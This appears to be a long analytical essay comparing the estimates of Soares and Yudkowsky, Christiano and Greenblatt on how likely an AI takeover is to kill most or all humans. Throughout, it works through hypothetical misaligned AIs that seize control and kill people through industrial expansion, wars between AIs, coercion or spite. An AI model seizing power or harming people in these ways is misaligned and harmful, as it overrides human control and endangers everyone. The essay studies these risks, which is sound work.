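All three rows reflect the same view of what an indifferent AI would do. Greenblatt broadly shares that view, yet he puts the chance of extinction at 25%. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that once humans stop being useful, their survival depends entirely on whether the AI cares about them.

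### Why they expect AIs not to care

In a 2025 interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares introduced the argument that AI would be indifferent to humans with an analogy to human evolution, a version of which he had used in the comments on his 2023 post. Monkeys spread their genes in many ways, such as by making sacrifices for their children and, to a lesser extent, their cousins. But they have no concept of genetic fitness, so nobody could make them pursue it just by telling them to. Similarly, training might give an AI habits that look kind without giving it human welfare as a goal.

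A commenter asked why language models weren't significant evidence against this, since they seem to care about people more than a little. Soares answered that a model can predict how a caring person would sound without caring itself. Even if it did care about something, he would expect it to care about things that merely correlate with what humans value, and a superintelligence that pursued those things to extremes would no longer produce what humans value.

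The commenter still objected that much of the writing Soares relied on was older than modern language models, and that companies now train models to favour some kinds of answers over others, which arguably gives them values. The commenter also argued that models understand human concepts well, so it should be easier to aim training at the right one. Soares agreed that language models don't find humans completely foreign, as people might once have worried an AI would, but he maintained that the hard part had always been getting an AI to care about what it understood.

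Neither side had a way to settle this in 2023, and it is still difficult because nobody can observe how an AI would behave with absolute power before it has that power. But if good behaviour in training is such weak evidence that an AI cares, it isn't clear what could persuade Soares that one does, except a much better understanding of how these systems work inside.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that a book with such a title should be full of evidence for its claim but isn't. They aren't neutral, since they run an AI company, Mechanize, and say that their critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world. But they have a point about this part of the argument. The examples of monkeys and horses illustrate well how an AI could fail to care about people, but they are weak grounds for near certainty that it would.

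### Is slight caring almost as hard as alignment?

Soares rejects what he calls a common intuition, that an AI might only have to care about people a tiny bit to keep them alive, because doing so takes so few resources. He thinks making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem, if the caring has to survive the AI becoming as capable as possible and reflecting on its goals. He doesn't argue for this in the post but refers readers to two older ideas. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that great intelligence can go with almost any goal. The fragility of value is the claim that most of the future's value disappears if a superintelligence pursues even a slightly wrong version of human values.

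*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the book's website, gives the longer argument. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs will pick up preferences from whatever their training data mentions, which they consider an odd human habit. For the sake of argument, they imagine an AI that picks up millions of preferences, including one for "free people getting what they want", and spends a billionth of the universe on that one. They expect the AI's other preferences to distort it. Similarly, people who want to preserve nature might still, if they could, get rid of the mosquitoes that kill children or give anaesthetic to animals that parasites eat alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them too.

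The wish itself also has many interpretations. Yudkowsky and Soares list several and say they are examples, not predictions. Sorting them by whether anyone survives gives a less clear result than the title of their book would suggest:

| What the AI does | Is every human dead? |
|---|---|
| Grants any wish within a small budget, until someone wishes for humanity's destruction | Yes |
| Keeps people apart and grants limited wishes, with which most ruin their minds or lives | No |
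| Builds a small world that satisfies people's cruel desires along with their kind ones | No |
| Holds people to the values of the 2020s for ever | No |
| Lets humanity develop, but steers it towards the AI's own strange tastes | Probably not, though extreme changes might count as death |
| Counts nearly all living things as people and builds a paradise for nematode worms | Possibly |
| Digitises everyone's brain and leaves the copies in a simulation | Depends on whether uploads count as survivors |

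Most of these seven futures are bad, and a few are horrible, but people are clearly alive in three of them. Everyone could also survive in an older thought experiment of Yudkowsky's, in which a superintelligence that has every human value except a liking for novelty makes everyone live the same "best" day over and over.

The fragility of value is therefore a better argument against a wonderful future than against human survival. An AI would need to understand a lot about people to make them flourish, but it might need to understand much less to leave them alive. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that an AI with a slightly wrong idea of people would replace them with something it liked better. That is possible and would mean extinction, but it requires a further claim about which mistakes are likely.

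A commenter on Soares's post proposed a kind of caring that might be easier to get. An AI trained on human culture might respect the boundaries of any being that matters morally, without being especially fond of humans. It would not want to create people if none existed, but it would avoid trampling on those who did. The commenter also thought that such an AI would build successors with the same scruples, because a successor without them would offend it.

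*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* similarly argues against the idea that a powerful optimiser must remake whatever it keeps. A superintelligence could run the world and still let weaker minds make their own decisions, just as physics determines every detail of people's lives without coercing them. If it chose to keep humanity at all, it could look after people very well with whatever resources it set aside for them.

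According to a summary in the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Yudkowsky thinks human kindness depended on many accidents of how humans came about, so an AI with a different history would be unlikely to end up kind. The strength of this argument depends on how much of that history an AI can pick up from human writing, the question debated in the exchange about language models. Christiano makes the best-known case that an AI would probably care slightly about humans, and Greenblatt has tried to work out whether humans would actually get resources as a result.

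### What Soares concedes

In the comments on his 2023 post, Soares was much less certain than its title implies. He said he hadn't thought much about whether people would literally die. He wasn't arguing with high confidence against humanity having a small future in an alien zoo, on an asteroid an AI had turned into a computer, or even around a star of its own. He also found it plausible that an AI would save people's brain states and sell them to aliens.

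Soares also conceded that it is "moderately likely" that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something rather like" humans. He expects such an AI to build an optimised replica of humanity, as nature lovers might redesign nature, and he counts this as killing us. The concession is therefore consistent with the claim that getting an AI to care even slightly about humans themselves is almost as hard as alignment.

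Greenblatt wouldn't count the replica as survival either, but he and Soares could disagree about the brain records. If an AI scanned everybody, destroyed their bodies and sold the scans to aliens who revived them, Soares would still say that everyone had died, but some of those people might pass Greenblatt's test of consent. The two therefore disagree partly about what death means.

Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky seems to have published a number for the chance of extinction given takeover. Soares wrote only that he assigned "low probability" to humans surviving under permanent confinement to the solar system with primitive technology. A critic who commented on MIRI's 2024 communications strategy thought that several people there put the chance of doom this century above 80% without a global pause. That is the critic's impression, and it concerns overall risk rather than risk given takeover.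 "Almost every takeover" fairly describes Yudkowsky and Soares's public position, but any exact figure would be a guess.

### Shulman's objection

Shulman thought that the uncertainty made the public message misleading. He wrote in reply to Soares that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who gets the "cosmic endowment", all the stars and galaxies that a civilisation from Earth could eventually reach. Yudkowsky had been telling podcast audiences that everyone would almost certainly die. If this was false, it could frighten people into worrying more about AI than they would if they knew the truth.

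Soares himself cared most about the cosmic endowment, so the claim was convenient for him. Shulman wanted to know whether Soares had checked it as carefully as he would have checked an inconvenient one. Shulman compared the claim to climate activists falsely saying that missing the next emissions target would soon kill 100% of humans.

Soares rejected the charge. He had meant his post only to explain why a completely indifferent AI would kill people, and he added a line at the top saying so. He agreed that he shouldn't say "humanity will die" if he meant that humanity would live on in confinement, but he didn't mean that. As far as he could see, every plausible way for humanity to continue involved something he would call death. He argued that people who believe in an afterlife still warn their friends about lethal dangers, and that he could do the same without mentioning brain records and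 aliens each time. He also suspected that people who say they care mainly about their own families would change their minds if they thought about it more.

Shulman accepted the clarification and said his remaining objections were to the argument itself. The post addressed why an AI wouldn't leave people alone when doing so would take so few resources, so weak reasons for sparing them were relevant, though Soares had treated those reasons as a different subject.

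I think Shulman was right about that, and MIRI's later messaging makes his complaint more important. In 2024 MIRI wrote that policymakers had to understand that building misaligned smarter-than-human systems "will kill everyone, including their children". A lawmaker would naturally take this to mean that nobody would be left alive, not that somebody might be living in an alien zoo.

By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares were addressing survival directly. On the page about slight caring, they say that confining humanity to a terrarium would be a cosmic tragedy, then set that aside and ask whether an AI would keep some happy humans in one. They call this "a narrow and unlikely outcome". In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the same site, they write that people more commonly just don't want a rogue superintelligence to kill them or their families and friends.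 That is close to what Shulman had said people cared about.

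## Christiano: half of takeovers kill most people

Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover would kill most people about half the time. He heads the Alignment Research Center and used to head the US government's AI Safety Institute. Before that, he led alignment work at OpenAI (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He agrees with Soares that an AI with no reason to spare people would probably kill them. But he doubts many AIs would be that indifferent, and he expects most deaths to have other causes, especially war between AIs.

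### Where the 50% comes from

In April 2023 Christiano told the podcast Bankless that there was perhaps a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead. He also mentioned "up to a 50-50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level (Fortune, 2023). Some people misread these figures, so he posted a list of his best guesses on LessWrong. In the list, "powerful AI" means AI that makes human labour obsolete.

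| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| – by AI that humans built | 15% |
| – later, by smarter AI that other AI built | 7% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| – because of a takeover | 11% |
| – for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

The 46% is the sum of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without one, and another 15% for failures such as a permanent dystopia. It is probably what he meant by "50-50" on the podcast. The chance that most people die, given a takeover, comes from two other rows:

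P(most die | takeover) = 0.11 / 0.22 = 50%

One reader noticed that this division misses some deaths, because the 11% covers only those within ten years of powerful AI. An AI could take over in year eight and make Earth unlivable in year fifteen. If such late deaths added three percentage points, the answer would be 14/22, or 64%. Christiano thinks almost all the takeover risk falls within the ten years, but the deaths could still come later, so his list gives at least 50%. He has separately put the chance that a takeover kills billions at about 50%, so he doesn't seem to expect many late deaths.

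Christiano also defines takeover more loosely than Greenblatt does. He means a world governed by AI systems after humans failed to build AIs that share human values or care a lot about helping people. That could include a world where people gradually handed control to such AIs and nobody fought. If he counted only takeovers in Greenblatt's sense, his conditional figure might well be higher.

### More than half is not everyone

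When a reader asked what "dying" meant, Christiano said he meant the chance that more than 50% of humans are killed. He added that this was fairly close to his expected fatalities, the average share of people killed.

Together the two statements tell us something about the deaths he has in mind. Suppose a share *a* of humanity dies in the worse half of takeovers and a share *b* in the milder half. If expected fatalities are also 50%, then

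0.5*a* + 0.5*b* = 0.5, so *a* + *b* = 1

Christiano's numbers fit either a 50% chance of extinction or a zero chance, depending on how many people the milder takeovers kill. If they kill nobody, the worse ones kill everyone. If they kill 10%, the worse ones kill 90%, and about 800 million people survive even those.

The reader who spotted the problem with the ten-year limit guessed that if most people died, the chance that everyone died would be below 70%. Combined with Christiano's 50%, that would put the chance of extinction after a takeover below 35%, but Christiano has never endorsed the reader's guess.

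Christiano hasn't always said "most", either. In a later discussion he called a 50% chance of misaligned AI "killing everyone" a much more reasonable best guess than 95%. He was comparing two simple public messages, so his explicit definition is a better guide to what he believes. Still, he has given roughly the same probability to billions dying, most people dying and everyone dying, which is consistent only if he thinks it's unlikely that billions would die and some people would survive.

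Christiano warned readers not to rely on the figures. He wrote that they had "0.5 significant figures" and that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Only the 15% for takeover by human-built AI was related to his day job, and he didn't recommend deferring to that figure either. He hadn't thought deeply about survival after a takeover, because whether the chance was 10%, 50% or 90% made little difference to his priorities.

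### What he has said since

Christiano has become much more worried about an imminent takeover, but he doesn't appear to have published a new estimate of how many people it would kill. When he joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026, he put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three (Christiano 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). He wrote that "most people could die" if people built superintelligence and permanently lost control of it. Two months later, in the interview with Patel, he put the risk of takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He was speaking there as a private citizen, not for the board (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

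He came closest to the conditional question in his Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks in Toronto that November. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as saying that many people would be "reasonably likely" to die during the transition, or shortly afterwards if humans couldn't keep their environment habitable. The article's subtitle, that AI will probably kill most of us, is a stronger claim, because "many" could be far fewer than half and he was talking about what would follow a takeover.

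*AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports another line from the lectures, that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. The most likely cause can have a probability below 50%. Cancer, the leading cause of death in Canada, accounts for only about a quarter of deaths, so an AI accident could come first at around 30%. If half of takeovers kill most people, and no other AI accidents count, a 30% risk of death would need a lifetime takeover risk of roughly 60%. Christiano may believe that, or he may now think takeovers are deadlier than he did in 2023.

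Two more figures from the lectures are easy to mistake for Christiano's old 50%. According to *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026), he compared the risk to a coin flip, but he meant the chance of a takeover if developers built AI as fast as they could. He also gave "maybe 20 percent" for AI misalignment preventing people from living normally within a year because of death, enslavement or collateral damage. The second figure combines death with outcomes that people survive, much as the surveys do.

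### What sparing people would cost

Christiano gave most of his reasoning in a long 2023 comment replying to Soares. He put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%, and complained that Soares had explained poorly why the chance wasn't more like 1%. He wanted Soares to say how much an AI would gain by killing people.

Christiano guessed that sparing people would reduce the resources an AI could eventually get by between a billionth and a trillionth. The AI would gain almost nothing from burning the biosphere for energy. The largest loss would come from delay, because building factories and power plants as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, so the AI would have to build more slowly to keep Earth liveable. He thought the delay would be more like a month than a year.

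He didn't show how a month turns into so small a fraction, but it is easy to check roughly. A patient AI loses resources by waiting mainly because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of its reach. If that happens over something like ten billion years, the cost of one month is

(1/12) / 10¹⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹²

or about one part in 120 billion, which is well within his range. If he were wrong about the month and the delay were ten years, the cost would still be only a billionth.

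A mature AI civilisation would also need few resources to guard against people. Christiano thought that even a moderately advanced one could bring the chance of serious inconvenience from humans below one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

Because sparing people would take such a tiny share of an AI's resources, Christiano argued, its weakest preferences about them would matter more than anything it could gain by using their atoms. He compared this with what humans spend on things they hardly care about. The world economy produces around $100 trillion a year, so a trillionth of it is $100 a year for all of humanity, and a billionth is $100,000. People would pay much more than $100 to protect the environment, help aliens, treat fictional characters well or show respect to gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

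Yudkowsky's example of the billionaire who won't hand over $77 involves a similar fraction but supports the opposite conclusion. Both comparisons seem right about people, who refuse most requests for trivial sums but also spend trivial sums on a huge range of odd causes. So even if keeping humans alive takes few resources, an AI would do it only if it had some reason to want them around, and a weak preference for people being dead could still lead it to kill them.

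### Would an AI care even slightly?

Christiano thinks a misaligned AI would probably care slightly about humans, because preferences form messily. Humans would have created the AI, interacted with it and looked like important actors in its world, so there are many ways it could end up caring about them a little, for better or worse. He knew of no plausible account of AI psychology that could justify confidence in complete indifference. He could see someone arguing that the chance of slight caring is as low as 50%, "but not 10%".

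Soares and others say that training gives developers poor control over what an AI wants, which is usually an argument for pessimism. Christiano agrees that control is poor, but infers that it is just as hard to be sure training would leave out every trace of concern for people.

A commenter shared Soares's worry that whatever an AI cared about would stop matching human welfare once the AI became superintelligent. Christiano answered such worries by arguing that respecting someone's preferences usually involves ideas like autonomy and self-determination, and that an AI wouldn't need a perfect theory of what humans would want on reflection to avoid killing them. Soares conceded that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents "in precisely the right way", there was a decent chance that people alive today would enjoy their future, but he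 doubted that an AI would get it precisely right.

Another objection, from a later discussion, is that whether someone acts kindly depends on what they would have to give up. Someone who would never normally eat a dog might do so if their children were starving. An AI that could turn all matter into more of whatever it loves might see every bit of matter as that parent sees food. But even people who love their children usually care about other things too, and the amount of matter at stake here is a billionth of the total or less.

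Christiano gives some weight to kindness but more to reasons of decision theory, including acausal trade, in which agents who can't communicate cooperate by predicting each other. For example, humans who kept control of AI could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and reward the ones that treat people well. An AI that had really won couldn't easily rule out being in such a simulation, and sparing people would take few of its resources. Humans would happily give up more than a billionth of a universe for this protection.

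Soares said that one such theory, on which agents cooperate because their decisions are correlated, looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he examined it. He had also argued that anyone out there with resources to give away would have endless other causes to support and might not choose to give humans a star system. Christiano replied that Soares and Yudkowsky had never given a plausible argument for rejecting these reasons altogether.

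### War between AIs

A 50% chance that a takeover kills most people looks surprisingly high if sparing them takes so few resources and AIs are likely to have some slight motive to do it. Christiano's main explanation is conflict between powerful AIs, which he considered the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

A month's delay costs a single ruler almost nothing because nobody else takes the galaxies in the meantime. With a rival, the month matters because the rival keeps growing. Suppose two AIs start out equal and each can double its industry in a fixed time. One pauses to protect the human habitat and the other doesn't. The rival's industry is then larger by a factor of 2 raised to the delay divided by the doubling time:

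| Invented doubling time | Rival's advantage after a two-day delay | Rival's advantage after a 30-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.05 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 7 days | 1.2 to 1 | 20 to 1 |

A 20-to-1 advantage would presumably decide a war, and even 1.2 to 1 might decide a close one. If the pause raised an AI's chance of losing everything by one percentage point, the AI would lose 1% of its expected resources, more than a billion times what an AI without rivals would lose by pausing for the same month. A motive strong enough to save people under a single ruler could therefore easily be too weak to save them in a war. The AIs might also seize resources that people need to live.

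This could happen even if both AIs prefer that humans survive. Each would slow down if it knew the other would, but without a way to check, neither does. Christiano lists such coordination failures among his reasons that a takeover might kill most people. Capable AIs would have a strong incentive to find a way to check, since each would lose almost nothing if both slowed down. How often people die this way therefore depends partly on how good AIs are at making binding agreements.

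Soares answered that he didn't particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources. He suspected that he and Christiano disagreed about how hard it would be for one AI to gain a decisive advantage and end the conflict quickly.

If Soares is right about this, the cause of death Christiano considered most important becomes much less likely. Sparing people might also delay the AI less, because Christiano thought that protecting the human habitat would set it back by hours or days, rather than a month, if takeoff were as fast as MIRI expects. A takeover as Soares imagines it would therefore be less dangerous to people in some ways, so his near certainty that everyone would die has to depend almost entirely on his view that the AI wouldn't care about them.

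### Killing to win, impatience and dislike

Weak AIs might also kill a lot of people during the takeover. They could threaten humans to make them back down, and carry out the threats. They might have no reliable way to stop people from fighting back except killing them.

This danger should shrink as AIs become more capable relative to humans, because they should have less need to kill in order to win. In 2026 Christiano was mostly describing superintelligence, which people would have very little chance of competing with. All else equal, that would lower his estimate of how likely a takeover is to kill most people, but he hasn't said whether it does.

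Finally, an AI's own preferences might conflict with human survival even if it had no enemies. It might want to turn Earth itself into a giant data centre. It might care little about having ten times as much of something, so the distant galaxies wouldn't be worth ten billion Earths to it, and giving up this planet would be a significant loss. Or it might be impatient. If it valued everything 10% less for each year it had to wait, it would lose about 0.9% of the total value from a month's delay, roughly a billion times as much as a patient AI would.

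A commenter suggested that an AI could avoid much of the delay by building first on the Moon, Mercury and the asteroids, where gravity is weaker and there is no air to slow a launch. The commenter still estimated a delay of about a month, which Christiano said seemed roughly right. He added that even an impatient AI might need only slight kindness to keep people alive in an unpleasant shelter, or to freeze them and revive them later.

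Christiano thought spite was much less likely in AIs than in humans, because it is hard to see how spite would help an AI do well in training. An AI that made threats would probably do so to achieve some other goal. The commenter who had raised the question said that something like spite could arise if companies trained AIs against one another to make them more competitive, or tried to instil a sense of justice in them, and that companies might do either.

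Christiano ranked killing by a wholly indifferent AI below the three other causes: war between AIs, weak AIs fighting humans, and preferences that conflict with human survival. If the four don't overlap and add up to his 50%, indifference accounts for less than 12.5 percentage points. If Soares is right that an indifferent AI would nearly always kill people, then on Christiano's view no more than about one takeover in eight would involve such an AI, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect almost all takeovers to involve one.

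### A similar estimate from a reader

Under Christiano's list, a commenter reached nearly the same place by a different route. The commenter set aside 33% for futures that fit none of their categories and gave misuse of AI a 10% chance of being an existential catastrophe. They thought AIs would be able to take over before anyone solved alignment 40% of the time. This seems to be how they got their 24% for takeover:

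0.67 × 0.90 × 0.40 ≈ 24%

The commenter pictured many humans living reasonable lives in about half of those takeovers, so they put the chance of everyone dying at 15 to 20%. That range fits if takeovers contribute 12 percentage points and misuse about 7. Unlike Christiano, the commenter was explicitly talking about everyone dying, and they seem to have assumed that the other half of takeovers would kill everyone.

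The agreement isn't strong evidence that either of them is right. The commenter described their own numbers as a quick sketch, and suspected that the two sets matched mostly because explicit probabilities carry so little information on this subject.

### Is 50% less alarming than 90%?

Later in 2023, Christiano argued in the comments on Soares's post about cosmopolitan values that Soares and Yudkowsky had no need to exaggerate. He wrote that a 50% chance that misaligned AI kills everyone was "practically as alarming" as a 95% chance, and a much more reasonable estimate.

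A commenter was puzzled, since 95% is almost twice 50%. The difference could also affect decisions. Someone who expects to die of old age if humanity never builds advanced AI might accept a 50% risk of death for a chance at something better, but not a 95% risk.

Christiano answered that losing control of the future with a 50% chance of death was about 70% as alarming as losing control with a 90% chance. In proportion to the deaths alone it would be 56%. The gap makes sense if loss of control is bad in itself. Call that badness L and the badness of certain death D, and assume that they simply add up:

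(L + 0.5D) / (L + 0.9D) = 0.7, so L ≈ 0.43D

On this reading he considers loss of control a bit less than half as bad as certain death. He also thought the difference was small compared with other things that affect how people respond, such as whether they believe a takeover could happen. Another participant argued that 50% might motivate people more than 90%, because at 90% the outcome can seem impossible to change.

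The commenter who objected was more worried about how people would imagine the half of takeovers that don't kill most people. Christiano had written a lot about AIs that spend a trillionth of their resources on kindness. A trillionth of what a superintelligence could acquire would be enough to give everyone alive a long and happy life, so readers might conclude that a takeover is equally likely to lead to death or a small utopia. Christiano replied that survival didn't imply this. The AI might keep people alive because of a bargain rather than kindness, and it could have other, stronger preferences about what to do with them.

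## Greenblatt: a one in four chance of extinction

Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025) is the most detailed published estimate of what a takeover would do to people. Christiano listed several ways a takeover could kill people but didn't say how much each contributes to his 50%. Greenblatt put a probability on each cause of death and combined them into a 25% chance of extinction and expected fatalities of 50%.

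Greenblatt called his notes "pretty low-effort" and left out most of the case for why an AI might want people alive, because he ran out of time. When LessWrong's moderators highlighted the post, he wrote that he would have preferred them to pick a better one, though he didn't know of any. He started writing to explain why he thought extinction was much *more* likely than somebody else did, but his numbers also served as a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book people were discussing at the time. He thinks that, on most views, someone who moved from 10% to 90% on extinction given takeover could carry on with the same plans.

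### Industrial expansion

Most of the calculation concerns an AI that has already won and is building factories as fast as it can. Greenblatt asks whether it has any motive to spare humans, and whether that motive is strong enough to make a difference. He puts the chance of at least a small motive at 85%, and thinks a small motive would fail to save people about 20% of the time:

0.85 × (1 − 0.20) = 68%

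He rounds this to 70%. He also sees perhaps a 30% chance of a large motive, one worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources. A large motive would overcome most of what defeats a small one, so he lowers the failure rate to 15%:

0.85 × (1 − 0.15) ≈ 72%

That adjustment is about right. If 30% of the AIs with a motive had a large one, and large motives never failed, the failure rate would be 0.70 × 20% = 14%.

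Some AIs might not want to expand quickly, perhaps because they dislike change, but Greenblatt gives this only a little weight. If several AIs share power, one that wants to expand is enough for rapid expansion to happen, unless the others fight it or reach an agreement with it. An AI that isn't expanding could also kill people as a side effect of something else. Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance that the expansion kills a large share of humanity and a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

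Greenblatt doesn't explain how he gets from 25% to 15%. But 15% is exactly the chance that the AI has no motive to spare anyone (1 − 0.85), and he thinks everyone would die in that case. If the figure comes from there, he is assuming that an AI whose motive to spare people fails would kill a great many of them but never all. That makes sense for an AI that only has time to save some people, but less sense for one that means to save people and forgets.

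Survival in this calculation needn't look much like life today. In the comments, Greenblatt described an AI that builds at full speed until it can make shelters, pauses while it moves people into them, and then resumes building, wrecking the planet outside. He thought the pause would last less than a year and probably less than a month. Looking after people from then on would take almost none of the AI's resources. Even if it gave humans a whole star after a few decades, they would have less than one part in 10²⁰ of the resources of all the galaxies it could reach.

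### How a weak motive can fail

The 20% failure rate covers impatience, competition and neglect, and Greenblatt doesn't say how he divides it between them.

By his standard, an AI is too impatient if a month's delay would make it lose much more than a millionth of what it hopes to gain. An AI that valued things just 0.0012% less for each year it had to wait would lose a millionth in a month, yet it would be remarkably patient by human standards. At 1% a year, a low rate for a human government, it would lose about one part in 1,200, and only an AI with a strong motive would accept that loss.

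Greenblatt expects impatient AIs to be rarer among those that take over, because much of what they wanted would have lost its value to them by the time they won, and because they would be more willing to accept a deal from humans. This reasoning holds for very impatient AIs, but an AI that discounts the future by 1% a year would lose only a few percent of the value by spending several years on a takeover, so its impatience would hardly deter it.

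Competition could make a short delay disastrous, as in Christiano's account of war between AIs. Greenblatt says this would happen only if the AIs couldn't coordinate and an AI that spared people on its own would lose a substantial share of its resources.

Neglect is a stranger possibility, in which an AI wants people to live, and knows that it does, but never acts on it. Greenblatt points out that human organisations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities unrelated to their main work, even when acting would cost almost nothing. The owners of a construction company might gladly pay a dollar to save a bird's nest, but their diggers will probably flatten it anyway, because looking for nests is nobody's job. An AI running a huge industrial expansion might be better at small side projects, and Greenblatt considers neglect plausible but unlikely. He puts ordinary mistakes and irrationality in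 the same category.

### The other causes, and the total

Greenblatt gives an 8% chance that an AI causes mass death because it actively wants to kill people or do something equivalent to them, and a 4% chance that it causes extinction for this reason. An AI might want this because it picked up a distorted goal about humans in training. It might also harm people to threaten someone who cares about them, though he expects that to produce outcomes worse than death.

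Greenblatt thinks distorted goals, such as an odd wish to harm the people alive now, are unlikely to last, because an AI that reflected on its values would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of those people. But the same reasoning counts against kindness, since reflection might also remove an odd wish to keep them alive. His best reply is probably one he gives elsewhere, that respecting what existing beings want is a fairly natural value.

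The takeover itself and any failed attempts before it could also kill people. Assuming industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt guesses that the takeover would kill 25% of people on average and have a 5% chance of killing everyone.

| Cause | Mass death | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| A wish to kill people or do something equivalent | 8% | 4% |
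| The takeover itself | 25% of people die on average | 5% |

Humanity survives only if it escapes all three:

1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 22%

Adding the last column gives 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. If expansion could never cause extinction, the other two causes would still leave a 9% chance of it.

For expected fatalities, he says that around 35% of people die in the futures where humanity survives:

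0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%

He doesn't show where the 35% comes from, but it roughly follows from his other figures. He thinks expansion kills about 30% of people on average. Of that, 15 percentage points come from extinction, 7 from other futures in which a large share die, and 7 from milder ones. The last two total 14 points and come from the 85% of futures in which expansion doesn't cause extinction, so expansion kills about 16% of people in those futures. By the same calculation, the takeover kills about 21% of people when it doesn't kill everyone, and a wish to kill might add 3%. If these risks are independent, about 64% of people survive (0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97) and 36% die.

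So Greenblatt's arithmetic is consistent, whether or not the inputs are right. It also implies that about half of the expected deaths after a takeover would occur in futures where some people survive.

### Where a motive would come from

The total depends mostly on the 85% figure. When a commenter asked how much of that figure came from the AI's own values and how much from trade with others who want humans alive, Greenblatt attributed maybe 60% to trade and 40% to the AI's values.

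He later gave separate probabilities for two reasons an AI might spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping humans alive. He put the chance that it would itself care enough to do so at 35%, and the chance that trade would give it a reason to at 75%, but only if the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. Elsewhere in the comments, he put the chance that an AI would be kind enough to want humans alive at roughly 50%, then edited this to above 50%, so his 35% estimate isn't very stable.

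If the conditions on trade always held, and the two sources were independent, the chance of at least one motive would be

1 − 0.65 × 0.25 ≈ 84%

This almost matches his original 85%. But if the conditions held only two-thirds of the time, trade would work half the time and the result would fall to about 68% (1 − 0.65 × 0.50). Greenblatt also agrees that the two sources aren't independent. If humans turned out, after careful thought, not to care about rescuing other humans, he would expect less kindness from AIs and fewer offers from trading partners, which makes both more likely to fail together.

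Without trade, his figures imply a much higher chance of extinction. If only the 35% of AIs that care about people for their own reasons spare them during the expansion, and everyone dies under the rest, the chance is 1 − 0.35 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 68%.

Greenblatt largely agrees with Christiano about the AI's own values. He thinks an AI is reasonably likely to end up with a little respect for the preferences of existing intelligent beings, even if companies do only as much alignment work as is commercially convenient. A commenter objected that very few possible minds would have this respect. If AIs had a decent chance of developing it by default, the commenter argued, the alignment problem would be 90% solved, because developers would only have to amplify a concern that was already there. But developers would first have to find that concern, and if it gets only a billionth of an AI's resources,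 they would have to amplify it a great deal.

Greenblatt asked another commenter to imagine that humans kept control of the future and met aliens who wanted to stay on their planet and not become computer parts. Would humans do something to them that the aliens considered as bad as death? The commenter replied by describing a planet of conscious beings whose conventional morality tells them to build a superintelligence that will turn them all, including their children, into paperclips. The commenter predicted that many humans would demand violent intervention. They probably would, but mainly to keep the children alive. The example shows that humans might override what aliens want, which is less extreme than exterminating them.

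### A slight preference or a share of resources

A commenter argued that Greenblatt had wrongly gone from "the AI cares slightly about people" to "the AI spends a slight share of its resources on people". In the commenter's example, someone who thinks a peach is worth $5 and an apple 5 cents doesn't spend 1% of their fruit money on apples. They buy only peaches. Similarly, suppose an AI had to give up one galaxy to preserve Earth. If it preferred the galaxy, it would take it, even if it already had billions of others. It would choose Earth only if extra galaxies had become less valuable to it, or if it liked variety for its own sake. The commenter therefore thought that caring slightly about people wouldn't lead an AI to preserve them by default, and that its mind would need some special feature for that to happen.

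Greenblatt replied that the commenter was describing a slight preference, whereas by a small motive he had meant a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources. He agreed that an AI that cared only about how the universe's matter ends up arranged wouldn't spare anyone, because it would want the matter humans were using. But people often care about other things too, and he thought even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. He compared the two attitudes to how people respond when they discover they are far richer than they thought. Some would keep giving the same share of their money to a cause, while others would give a smaller share because they had learned how much else the money could buy.

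The distinction matters enormously at this scale. A reader who commented on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* at Redwood's own site sketched the kind of AI that might spare people. It loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses as it likes. Killing eight billion people is therefore as bad for it as losing eight million stars, and the reader assumed that it would slow its expansion to avoid this. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach. With 100 billion stars in a galaxy, that is 300 billion stars a year, so the AI would be willing to wait

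8 million / 300 billion ≈ 0.000027 years

or about 14 minutes. By contrast, an AI willing to spend a ten-billionth of its resources could wait six months, because three galaxies are only about one part in five billion of everything it could reach.

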